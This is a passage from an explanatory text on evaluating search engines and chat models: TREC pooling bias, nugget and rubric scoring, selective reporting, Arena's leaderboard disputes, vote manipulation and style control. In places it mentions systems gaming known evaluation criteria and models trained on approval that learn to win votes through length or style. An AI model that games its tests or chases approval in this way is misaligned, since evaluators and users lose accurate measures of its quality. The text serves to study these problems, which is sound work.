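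*How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998) examined whether TREC's pools led to this kind of unfairness. The test treats a run from the pool as if it were a newcomer by removing the relevant documents that only this run contributed, then scoring the run again. In the example, only B contributed the magazine article, so B's score would fall from 1.63 to 1.00 and A's would stay the same.

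Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) report in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* that Zobel found average score changes of 0.5% for one TREC collection and 2.2% for another. Later evaluators removed everything that only one research group had found, since a group's runs tend to resemble each other. This stricter test changed scores by 0.8% for the 1999 collection. Changing assessors can shift scores by about as much, so researchers considered these collections reusable. Two collections for searching across languages did worse, with changes of 6.3% and 8.0%.

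Zobel concluded that comparisons between systems were reliable but that many relevant documents probably remained unfound. If all the runs work in similar ways, they may miss the same documents, and Zobel's test of removing one run's contributions won't reveal the gap.

### When the pool misses relevant documents

In 2005, TREC built a collection of about a million news stories. The pool of documents to judge looked promising because it drew on 50 varied runs, several of them guided by people, but assessors could read only the top 55 documents from each. One run, from the company Sabir Research, used queries built from documents that assessors had judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection. Its score was middling, but it contributed about 405 relevant documents that no other run had found. If those documents had not been judged, the run's mean average precision, a measure that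 rewards placing relevant documents early, would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266.

Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the words in the topic titles. Most systems reasonably rank documents containing those words first. In a small collection, such documents run out before the cutoff, so the pool also includes relevant documents that use other words. In a large collection, they can fill all 55 places. The judged relevant documents then favour systems that match title words, and a system that finds differently worded documents gets too little credit. Judging more of each system's results would help, but the pool would have to grow with the collection, and assessors' budgets don't grow with it.

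Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees had proposed another remedy in 2004. Their measure, bpref, ignores unjudged documents and compares only the judged ones. If R is the number of documents judged relevant, then

bpref = (1/R) × the sum of (1 − n/R) over the judged relevant documents that the system returned

In this formula, n is the number of documents judged not relevant that the system ranked above the relevant one, capped at R. In the example, R is 2. Engines B and C both score 1.0, and A scores 0.5 because it missed the magazine article. C's unjudged page no longer lowers its score, but it doesn't raise it either. An engine could put five unjudged junk pages above the agency's page and still score 1.0. Bpref also doesn't remove the bias towards title words, because the judged documents are still an unrepresentative sample.

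Evaluators can get a more representative sample by drawing documents at random from further down the lists. They then weight each relevant document by the inverse of its chance of selection, as inverse propensity weighting does with clicks. If assessors read a random tenth of 900 documents and found four relevant ones, they would estimate that 40 of the 900 are relevant, with a standard error of almost 20. Soboroff (2007) describes a TREC track that judged a shallow pool first and then a random sample of further documents. The sample ranked the systems somewhat differently from the pool, which could reflect bias in the pool or noise in the sample.

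### Neural rankers on a 1999 collection

Neural rankers use trained language models to score documents, so they can match a query to a page that shares few of its words. Some researchers expected these rankers to score too low on old collections. Voorhees and colleagues tested this by building new pools for the 1999 collection from three neural runs, two keyword-based runs and 52 of the original runs that had not contributed to the pools before. Assessors read 3,842 previously unjudged documents and found only 158 relevant. No run gained more than 23 relevant documents, or about one for every two topics.

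Adding the new judgments barely changed the order of the 134 runs. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.993 for mean average precision and 0.999 for precision at ten. Results on single topics were less stable. On one topic with 28 known relevant documents, assessors found four more, and a neural run rose 53 places, although its score was still very low.

The three neural rankers were not strong. The team had trained them on other text, and two scored below the plain keyword baseline. Better-adapted rankers might find more unjudged relevant documents, but they would be seriously underrated only if they ranked many of these above most of the known relevant documents. The finding also applies to a collection that was unusually expensive to build. Its pool included runs in which people had steered the search, and these alone supplied 1,131 of the relevant documents. A shallow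 pool drawn from similar systems would not give new rankers the same protection against being underrated.

### Filling the gaps with model judgments

Otero and Parapar (2026), in *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, tried a cheaper way to deepen a pool. People judge only the top three documents from each system, and a language model judges the rest of the top ten. In their proposed version, the model first reads documents that people have judged for the topic and writes a description of what makes a document relevant, then applies that description to the unjudged documents.

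The table shows how well each set of labels reproduced the conclusions drawn from the full human judgments about which systems differed significantly. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The description came from relevant documents only.

| Collection | People's top-three judgments only | Plus a model with no guidance | Plus a model with the description |
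| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web passages, 2019 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Web passages, 2020 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| TREC-8 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

On all three collections, filling the gaps with the unguided model's labels was worse than leaving them empty. Labels made with the description were better than gaps on short passages, but not on TREC-8's much longer documents. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, is small, so a stronger one might do better on long documents.

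### Why these repairs fail for chat

All these methods need new systems to return many of the same documents as old ones, but the answers of different chat models don't overlap. Ignoring unjudged texts instead of scoring them zero, as bpref does, leaves nothing to score. In the leave-one-out test, each model would lose all its judgments, because no other model wrote the same answers. Judging a random sample of one model's answers doesn't help evaluate the next model. A model judge can grade every new answer, but it has to make fresh judgments each time.

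Evaluators can still reuse a judgment if it applies to something that many different answers share, such as a fact they should all contain.

### Nuggets

TREC faced this problem in 2003, when its question-answering track included requests for definitions, and systems could word their answers in many ways. Voorhees described a two-step procedure. An assessor first reads relevant documents and lists nuggets, each a fact that an answer either contains or doesn't, and marks as vital those that a good answer must include. Then the assessor reads each answer and records which nuggets it contains, whatever the wording. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) later adapted this procedure for language models.

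For the rice question, the vital nuggets might be that cooked rice keeps for four days at most, that it should be refrigerated quickly, and that unsafe rice may smell normal. Storing it in a sealed container could be a useful extra. The answer that recommends six days in a sealed container contains the extra but none of the vital nuggets, so it scores 0 out of 3. An answer of only "up to four days" scores 1 out of 3. The list works for any future model, but someone still has to compare each new answer with it.

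In 2024, the TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation revived the nugget method. Systems in this track find documents and write an answer with citations. Creating a list of nuggets by hand took an assessor about two and a half hours per topic. Pradeep and colleagues had GPT-4o draft nuggets from the relevant documents, mark the vital ones and check each answer for them. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

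The comparison between fully automatic and human scores covered 45 runs. When people had edited the draft nuggets and checked the answers themselves, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.887, meaning that about 94% of pairs were in the same order. When people had written the nuggets from scratch, it was 0.727, or 86% of pairs. Part of that drop comes from having only 20 topics instead of 36. Another possible cause is that the drafts influenced the people who edited them.

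Agreement on individual topics was much lower. With edited nuggets, tau averaged 0.49 per topic, so about a quarter of pairs were in the wrong order. It rose to 0.66 when GPT-4o only checked the answers against the people's nuggets. A developer can therefore use the automatic scores to compare systems over many questions, but not to find out why one answer failed.

Scores also depend on who does the checking. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors, judging 27% of the edited nuggets fully supported compared with their 36%. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was more lenient than people, giving all 20 manually assessed runs higher scores than they did with the same nuggets. People gave their top-ranked run 0.39, while the model gave it 0.48. Scores from human and model checks are therefore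 not comparable, even when the nugget list is the same.

### What nuggets leave out

A nugget score measures recall, so it counts how many of the listed facts an answer includes, with no penalty for errors in the rest of the answer. An answer that contains all three vital facts about rice gets full marks even if it adds that reheating makes older rice safe, although reheating doesn't reliably destroy the toxin. Tone and order don't affect the score either. An answer that gives the four-day limit in its first sentence scores the same as one that gives it after a lot of advice about containers.

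The TREC track catches some invented claims by grading citations separately. Assessors compare each sentence with the first document it cites and give 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partially supported sentence and one with no citation, the average over sentences is 0.50, because the uncited sentence counts as zero. The average over citations is 0.75. Reporting both figures shows when a system cites accurately but rarely. However, a sentence recommending six days would still get full marks if the cited page made the same mistake, and many ordinary chat answers have no citations to check.

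Nugget lists can have gaps, as pools can. An assessor can add a missing point that is correct and useful, but must then check the older answers for it. The list also has to stay secret, because *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that systems could reach near-perfect scores when developers knew or could predict the nuggets.

### Nugget scores and votes

Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, tested whether nuggets could explain people's votes. They used 5,103 battles from Search Arena, the part of Chatbot Arena where models can search the web. For each battle, GPT-4.1 listed about 12 nuggets and checked both answers against them. The researchers treated small differences in score as ties.

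Voters picked a winner in 3,475 of these battles. The nugget scores favoured the same answer in 54% of them, favoured the other answer in 24%, and were tied in the rest. When GPT-4.1 judged each pair of answers as a whole, it agreed with the voter 66% of the time and disagreed 32% of the time. The whole-answer judge looks better mainly because it almost never called a tie. Excluding each method's ties, the nugget scores agreed with the voter 70% of the time and the judge 68%.

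Nugget scores contradicted visitors' preferences more often when prompts were ambiguous. One visitor typed only "Potatoes". One model wrote about history and nutrition, and the other about cooking and varieties. The history answer got the higher nugget score, but the visitor preferred the cooking answer, and no list of facts could have determined that preference.

These nuggets were not reusable judgments in the TREC sense, because GPT-4.1 made a new list for each battle from web pages and the two competing answers. A false claim in either answer could become a nugget, so that answer would get credit for containing it. When the team left out the web pages and used only the answers, agreement with voters barely changed. Such nugget scores may therefore show which answer covers more points, but their agreement with votes is not evidence that the points are true.

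### Rubrics for tasks without fixed facts

Many chat requests have no list of facts to find. A rubric written for one prompt can instead list what any good response should do and give each item a number of points. Farzi and Dietz proposed a form of this in 2024 in which the rubric is a set of questions that an answer must address. Rubrics can also cover style and subtract points for harm. For instance, the rubric for an email asking a landlord to repair a boiler might be:

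| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Describes the fault and when it began | 3 |
| Asks for a repair date | 3 |
| Is polite but firm | 2 |
| Is under 150 words | 1 |
| Invents events that the user did not mention | −4 |

An email that meets the four positive criteria but refers to an imaginary phone call scores 5 out of 9. The phone call would not have lowered a nugget score. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) also subtracts points for undesirable content, using criteria written by 262 physicians for 5,000 health conversations.

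A rubric covers only the faults and strengths that its author foresaw. If the email threatens to withhold rent and the rubric doesn't mention threats, the evaluator must ignore the threat or stretch another criterion to cover it. The weights are as arbitrary as the gain values in NDCG, and changing them can change which model wins. A rubric also can't distinguish between models that all meet its criteria, even if people would still clearly prefer one email to another. Evaluators can reuse a rubric, but criteria such as "polite but firm" still require a new judgment for every response.

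### Ranking an answer among judged documents

Heineking, Probst and colleagues, in *Ranking Generated Answers*, found a way to use old relevance judgments without writing nuggets or rubrics. They took 50 health questions and 6,692 web documents that people had already judged for relevance, readability and credibility. They tried several ranking models on these documents and chose the one whose order best matched the human labels. Then they added each generated answer to the documents for its question and had the ranking model sort them all. The answer's score is

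1 − (rank of the answer / number of documents for the question)

An answer that outranks nearly all the documents scores close to 1. The human labels don't cover the new answer. They show only that the ranking model can sort web pages, so the evaluator has to assume that it can also sort generated text.

To check this, a doctor on the team ranked five texts for each of 20 questions: a web page and answers from four models. The average tau between the doctor's rankings and the ranking model's was 0.64, so they agreed on the order of roughly four pairs of texts out of five. The comparison was fairly easy, because the answers ranged from ChatGPT's to those of GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. The doctor and the ranking model agreed less on the best answer. The doctor put ChatGPT first for 19 questions, and the ranking model put it first for 13.

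The scores are also too close to the maximum to distinguish models well. ChatGPT averaged 0.998 and the much smaller Llama-2 7B averaged 0.995, so both outranked almost every web page. Those models date from 2023, and current ones would score even closer to the maximum. Harder questions or better documents might spread the scores out, but the ranking model would still score how well a text fits the question. It could rank a fluent answer recommending six days for rice above the agency's page, because nothing in the procedure checks the number.

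## Gaming by tuning and selective reporting

With reusable judgments, a developer can score a new system in minutes. The developer can also score hundreds of versions and publish only the best one, which raises the reported score without necessarily improving the product. Search researchers dealt with this problem, and with misleading comparisons and business metrics, long before anyone ranked chat models by votes.

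### Tuning to a known collection

Developers often train a ranker to maximise a smoother substitute for NDCG on queries that assessors have already labelled. This is fine as long as the reported score comes from other queries. But if the developer checks every new version against the test queries and keeps the ones that score better, the test queries gradually become training data.

Suppose a team makes 20 equally good versions of a ranker and scores them on the same 50 queries. Each version's mean NDCG varies independently by chance, with a standard error of 0.02. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winning version will look about 0.037 better than it is. An ordinary significance test on that version won't detect this, because it assumes the team made only one comparison.

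*MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) compares how well different kinds of evaluation resist tuning and selective reporting. Live experiments and TREC do best because both use new data each time. TREC's participants get new topics every year and submit their rankings before assessors judge any documents for them, so nobody can check a ranking against the answers and then try another version. Public leaderboards are weaker because they allow repeated submissions. Reusable test collections are the weakest because researchers can run as many private tests as they like and leave no record of the failures.

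The team runs its own public leaderboards, based on the large MS MARCO search data sets. It limits how often each group can submit and publishes every submission so that others can see which groups submit repeatedly. On the document leaderboard, it also had participants rank documents for 45 extra queries that didn't count towards the public score. If a group's results improve on the 5,793 public queries but not on the other 45, the group has probably been tuning to the test, though 45 queries give only a rough check.

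Craswell and colleagues also resampled the public queries 1,000 times. The leading document ranker stayed first in 91% of the samples, so its lead didn't depend on a few lucky queries. But resampling can't detect tuning, because every sample comes from the same queries developers tuned on.

A tougher check is to change the labels too. MS MARCO marks roughly one relevant result per query, and the organisers worried that large models were merely learning the quirks of that labelling. They had TREC's assessors grade many documents per query on a four-point scale. Models trained on the sparse labels still did much better than older methods, so most of their advantage did not come from those quirks.

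### Weak baselines

A new method can also look good because the baseline is weak. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) reviewed a decade of published results on TREC collections. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant, but the review found little evidence that search technology had improved over the period. Many of the baselines scored below the median system from the original TREC.

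The survey covered 108 papers, according to a workshop version by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*. Their authors had used 83 variants of 11 basic collections, which made it hard for readers to notice the lack of progress. On the 1998 collection, the freely available search system Terrier beat all but four of the results published after its release in 2005. Only three papers reported a score above that of the best automatic run from the original TREC, although later authors could see the judgments and the original participants couldn't. (The best original run may have been partly lucky, as the team acknowledges, and one web search task did show steady progress.)

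Small gains over weak baselines can't be added together if the methods fix the same failures. Suppose one team adds synonyms to a basic ranker and gains 0.03, and another adds a spelling corrector and also gains 0.03. If both additions mostly help the ranker find the same documents, using both might gain only 0.035.

Ten years later, *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) found the same habits in 109 papers that used a TREC collection from 2004. A third of the papers used a baseline below the original median, and 60% reported best results that were worse than those of a standard public system with default settings. The highest score came from a 2009 paper.

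The team then added five neural ranking models to a strong baseline, and only one improved it significantly. In its original paper, that model had raised average precision by 0.024 over a baseline of 0.255. On the strong baseline of 0.303, it added 0.012, half as much.

A large advance is still visible against a strong baseline. In January 2019, the first ranker built on the language model BERT produced a big jump on the MS MARCO passage leaderboard, and many other groups reproduced it. Lin's (2018) complaint about cherry-picked comparisons had prompted Yang and colleagues' study, but Lin later retracted the criticism of neural rankers.

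### The Bing bug and guardrail metrics

Live experiments avoid the reuse of old queries, but the team can still choose the wrong thing to measure. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug showed users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted. Revenue per user rose by more than 30% because people clicked on more ads, which were now better relative to the results.

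Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches, which made the extra queries look like success. Kohavi and colleagues split the total into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Suppose 1,000 people each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for 20,000 queries. A bug that worsens results and raises queries per session to 2.2 brings the total to 22,000. If the poor results eventually cut sessions to 8 per person, the total falls to 17,600. A short experiment might end before most of that decline.

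Bing made sessions per user a key part of its overall evaluation criterion, the measure that decides whether a change goes ahead, because satisfied users come back. Queries per session should fall, but only if users still complete their tasks, since users who give up can also make fewer queries. The team would count higher revenue as a gain only if it didn't reduce engagement measures such as sessions per user. Measures used as limits in this way are called guardrail metrics.

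A guardrail doesn't have to block every surprising gain. A later book with the same title, Kohavi's *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for ad titles that set off an automatic alert because revenue was suspiciously high. This time there was no bug. Revenue had risen by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the US alone, and the key measures of user experience had not worsened significantly. Anyone judging by revenue alone would have preferred the bug, which raised it by 30%.

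### The Leaderboard Illusion and Arena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that Arena's policies undermined the protection against tuning that visitors' new daily prompts seem to provide. The study covers about 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. The paper discloses that many of its authors work at Cohere, which competes with other developers on Arena.

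Their best-known finding is that developers could privately test unreleased models under code names, see the scores and publish only the score they liked. The team found 27 private variants from Meta on the main text leaderboard in the month before the Llama 4 release, and 43 when it included the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 in the first quarter of 2025, and academic laboratories had none. The team identified the developers by asking the anonymous models who had made them, so some attributions may be wrong.

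Arena answered in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The table sets the main claims and replies side by side.

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to private testing | An unstated policy favoured a few developers | The policy has been public since March 2024, and any developer can test as many variants as capacity allows |
| Effect of testing many variants | Up to about 100 points in a simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero |
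| Two identical copies of a model | Scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between | The error bars overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise |
| Share of data going to open models | 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, 8.9% for fully open-source ones | 40.9% for open models |
| How often models appear | Up to 34% of a day's battles for a Google or OpenAI model, at most 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka | The best models appear more often to improve visitors' experience |
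| Training on Arena data | A relative gain of up to 112% | The test was Arena-Hard, which has 500 fixed prompts and a model judge |

Both sides have a point about access. Arena reports that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it tested for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly in a future policy that all developers may test several variants, so the existing policy evidently hadn't made this clear. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested privately before their study.

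The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8%, which covered only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues' two categories of open models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's own figure of 40.9%.

Arena is also right about the identical copies, whose scores had error bars of about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, two equal models would differ by about 12 points on average, so the copies' 17-point gap is unremarkable. Still, a developer who published only the higher score would have moved up several places without improving the model. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so part of it is probably real.

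The training experiment is harder to interpret. The team trained three copies of a small model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% from Arena battles. When a model judge compared their answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, their win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. If the verdicts had been Arena votes, the total rise would equal about 200 points, but nobody showed that human voters would have agreed with the judge.

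Scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU stayed roughly flat, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, which shows that the models had not gained general knowledge. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit was specific to Arena. But practice on real conversations might make a model better at conversation in general, and a multiple-choice exam wouldn't measure that.

### How much of the gain is luck

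The simulated gain of 100 points and Arena's figure of 11 measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, points out that the simulation combined two effects. The best-scoring variant may have been lucky with its votes, or voters may really prefer it. (The size of the simulated gain is also unclear, because Singh and colleagues give about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.)

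Luck is easy to calculate if all the variants are equally good. With a standard error of 10 points per rating, the winner's expected overestimate is:

| Variants tested | Expected luck of the best, in points |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

An error of 10 points corresponds to roughly 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents. With 3,000 votes, the error falls to about 6 points, and the best of 50 variants would look about 14 points too good. This is close to Arena's figure of 11. Ties would bring the two figures closer because they make the votes less variable.

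Now suppose the variants really differ in how much Arena's voters like them, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Including the rating error of 10 points, the observed scores have a standard deviation of 18, so the best of 27 will score about 36 points above the average variant. About 11 of those points are luck and would disappear with fresh votes, but the other 25 are a real advantage with these voters and would remain.

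LMArena considers the second part a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It does benefit visitors who share the tastes of Arena's voters. But a rival that submits a single model, 20 points better than the first developer's average variant, would still finish about 5 points behind, no matter how many votes were cast. The ranking would accurately reflect which released model the voters prefer, but it would be a poor guide to which developer builds better models or which model suits people with other tastes.

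### Llama 4 Maverick and Arena's present rules

Fresh votes help only if people vote on the model that the developer releases. In April 2025, Meta's entry on the leaderboard was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which was not the Maverick model the public could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection, added the downloadable version and promised to tighten its rules.

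Arena's policy (2026), last updated in April, allows a developer to launch a model on the site up to two weeks before releasing it elsewhere. The developer must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested. The developer must also keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days, and can't stop a public model's test once it has begun.

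If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) applied a similar mark only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, and it required 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether the early votes stay in the calculation. If they do, and 1,000 early votes overstate a model's score by 20 points, the combined score is still about 7 points too high after 2,000 fresh votes. Counting only the fresh votes would remove this error.

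Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and to publish every score permanently, but the policy includes neither. Another complaint was that 205 of the 243 models had quietly stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. In response, Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

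Arena reweights battles to keep the scores fair when some models appear more often, but this doesn't change how much data each developer receives. A developer whose model appears ten times as often still sees about ten times as many prompts.

### Manipulated votes

Voters can also try to raise or lower a model's score. Arena hides the models' names, but someone who recognises a model's answers can vote for it regardless of quality. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found, using only simulations, that such voting could change Arena's rankings. The researchers informed Arena in August 2024 and helped to develop defences.

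The 2025 policy lists several safeguards, including bot detection on every chat and vote and a daily limit on votes per IP address. Arena has since described further filters in its changelog. In July 2025 it strengthened one that discards conversations where the visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity. These conversations account for less than 4% of votes. Another filter limits the influence of very common prompts and removes about 10% of votes. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

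When Arena began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings changed little. This suggests that the kinds of manipulation the filters can detect had not distorted the rankings much. It is weaker evidence about manipulators who avoid detection by voting normally most of the time.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, measure how vulnerable a ranking is to changed votes. They estimate how much each vote affects the result, change the most influential votes first and refit the scores. The table shows how many changes it took to replace the top model, up to a limit of 5% of the votes.

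| Data | Votes | Votes to reverse | Votes to add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample of Arena's text votes | 57,477 | 3 | 9 |
| Sample of Arena's vision votes | 29,849 | 25 | Not reached |
| Human votes on MT-Bench | 3,355 | 46 | Not reached |

The figure of three votes out of 57,477 mainly reflects a near tie between the top two models in that sample. Random changes had hardly any effect on the overall order. Moving a model across a chosen boundary in the ranking took 13 times as many changes on average when the move had to exceed the error bars. An attacker would have trouble reversing votes that other people had cast, so the figures for added votes are more realistic.

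Larger leads are harder to overturn. In a Bradley-Terry fit, turning one loss into a win raises a model's strength by about 4/n, where n is the number of votes comparing it with evenly matched opponents. Closing the 7-point gap at the top of Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 would therefore require changing about 1% of the runner-up's votes from losses to wins, or 200 votes if it had 20,000.

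Removing a whole model can disrupt a leaderboard more than changing a few votes. When the researchers deleted the most influential model from the sample of text votes, 28 others changed rank, one by 10 places. This supports Singh and colleagues' concern about retired models, at least if Arena also deletes those models' old battles. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest delaying updates to a leaderboard with a low robustness score, or collecting more votes on the pairs that matter most.

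### Search remedies and live prompts

Arena has less need of the remedy for weak baselines because its models all compete in the same pool as the current leaders, so developers can't choose easy opponents. But they can choose which result to advertise. Arena publishes separate leaderboards for text, vision, code and search, and eight more for occupational fields. A developer who advertises only a model's best rank benefits from luck, just as one who reports only the best of many variants does.

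Arena could easily copy MS MARCO's practice of publishing every submission. Even if it kept the scores of unreleased variants private, it could state next to each released model how many variants the developer had tested. Readers could then estimate how much of a preliminary score might be luck.

Guardrail metrics also suit chat if they measure something other than approval. A developer who releases whichever variant wins the most votes could require that variant to make no more factual errors than the previous model on questions with known answers. Bing's main measure, sessions per user, would be a less useful guardrail because people may be satisfied with a wrong answer and come back.

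Fresh queries lose much of their value in chat because developers receive so many of them. Arena shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models, and a company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends it. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues also found that 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

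Most prompts aren't repeated, so memorised answers can explain only a small part of any gain. Developers can learn more from general patterns in what visitors ask and which answers they choose. When the same visitors write new prompts, they judge the answers by tastes the developer has already trained for. Search developers can also learn users' tastes, but they can't rewrite every result to suit those tastes, as chat developers can.

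Arena doesn't regard this as a problem. According to The Decoder, it thinks it's good if testing and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people. Those preferences may not match other people's. In one released sample of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer.

An evaluator could test for the difference much as MS MARCO's organisers did with their hidden queries and new labels. The evaluator would collect prompts and votes from people outside Arena, keep this data hidden from all developers, and check whether the models that gained most on Arena also gained on it.

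## Answers written to win approval

Website owners profit from a high search ranking whether or not the page deserves it, so some write for the ranking algorithm instead of the reader. Search companies have fought this since the 1990s. Chat evaluation has a related problem, but there the model being tested writes the text, and its developer has usually trained it on people's approval.

### Spam, clickbait and who writes them

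Early search engines relied heavily on how often a page contained the query's words. Spammers responded by filling pages with popular terms, sometimes in white type on a white background. Engines can look for signs of this in the page itself. Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues trained a classifier for *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006), using features such as the length of a page's title and how much the page shrinks when compressed, since repetitive text compresses well. The classifier caught 86% of the spam in a set of 17,168 pages labelled by people, and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other pages.

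An author can rewrite a page to get past such a filter, so search engines also use evidence that the author doesn't control. Google's PageRank, which Brin and Page described in 1998, treats a link as an endorsement. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. Spammers then built link farms, large groups of sites that link to one another. To counter these, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed TrustRank in 2004. It starts from a small set of sites that people have checked and passes trust along their links, so a link farm gets little unless a trusted site links to it.

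Clickbait manipulates users rather than the ranking algorithm. Yue, Patel and Roehrig (2010), in *Beyond Position Bias*, found that Google users clicked more on results with more bold words in the title, even after accounting for the results' positions. Measuring dwell time, or how long readers stay on a page, helps because readers misled by a title tend to return to the results quickly. But authors can pad their pages to keep readers longer.

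In all these cases the cheating comes from outside the search engine, and the engine's developers can improve their product by demoting spam pages. Evaluators can do the same with a test collection. Cormack, Smucker and Clarke applied a simple spam classifier to the billion web pages that TREC used in 2009. Filtering out the spam improved the scores of nearly every system that had taken part.

Training a chat model on approval strengthens whatever traits win approval, even if nobody at the company intends to deceive users. This happens in training, so a chat evaluator has no third party to filter out.

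The evaluator may even depend for income on the companies whose models it ranks. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. The service is aimed at AI developers and other businesses, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). This gives Arena a reason not to offend the companies it has to police, though it is not evidence that money has changed a ranking.

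### Adjusting for length and formatting

Length is the best-documented trait that wins approval. The model judge in the benchmark AlpacaEval, for example, favored long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64% of the time when told to write at length and 23% when told to be concise.

They corrected for this with a regression:

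log-odds(model beats opponent) = strength gap + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + prompt term

The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The prompt term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. After fitting the regression, the team set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rates. GPT-4 Turbo's verbose and concise versions now won 52% and 42%, a much narrower gap than before.

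The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's default ranking didn't adjust for length at the time, so it may have favored long answers too. The better match suggests only that the model judge was more biased toward them than Arena's voters were.

Arena introduced its own adjustment, style control, in August 2024. Style control removes the average effect of length and formatting from preference scores. In *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

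log-odds(A beats B) = a − b + β1 × length + β2 × headers + β3 × bold + β4 × lists

Each of the four variables is the amount in A's answer minus the amount in B's, divided by the sum of the two, then put on a common scale. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for the other two. So if two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is longer by one standard deviation should win 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 points. With style control on, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

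To see how the adjustment works, suppose it accounts for only one style variable, which answer is longer. Models A and B are compared 1,000 times, and A's answer is usually longer.

| Battles | Number | A's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's answer is longer | 900 | 621 (69%) |
| B's answer is longer | 100 | 50 (50%) |

A wins 67% of comparisons overall, a lead of 124 points. The log-odds of A winning are 0.80 when its answer is longer and 0 when it is shorter. Half the sum of these two values is the gap in strength, and half their difference is the effect of length, so both are 0.40. After adjusting for length, A's lead is about 70 points, or a 60% win rate.

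This is the same arithmetic that separates strength from position bias, but the result is less trustworthy because Arena can randomize which side of the screen an answer appears on, and nobody randomizes its length. An answer may be longer because it contains something useful, such as a warning that spoiled rice can smell normal. If voters chose the answer for its warning, the regression would still attribute some of those votes to length instead of to the model. Votes alone can't show how often this happens. An evaluator could find out by having editors shorten or pad answers without changing the facts, then showing voters the different versions.

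### What style control misses

A more basic objection is that good formatting is part of a good answer. Storage times for ten kinds of leftovers are easier to read in a table than in a paragraph, and people who choose a model will see its answers with the formatting included. Arena itself now says that it isn't wrong to reward style, because communicating well is essential in chat. It is more concerned that style may hide errors.

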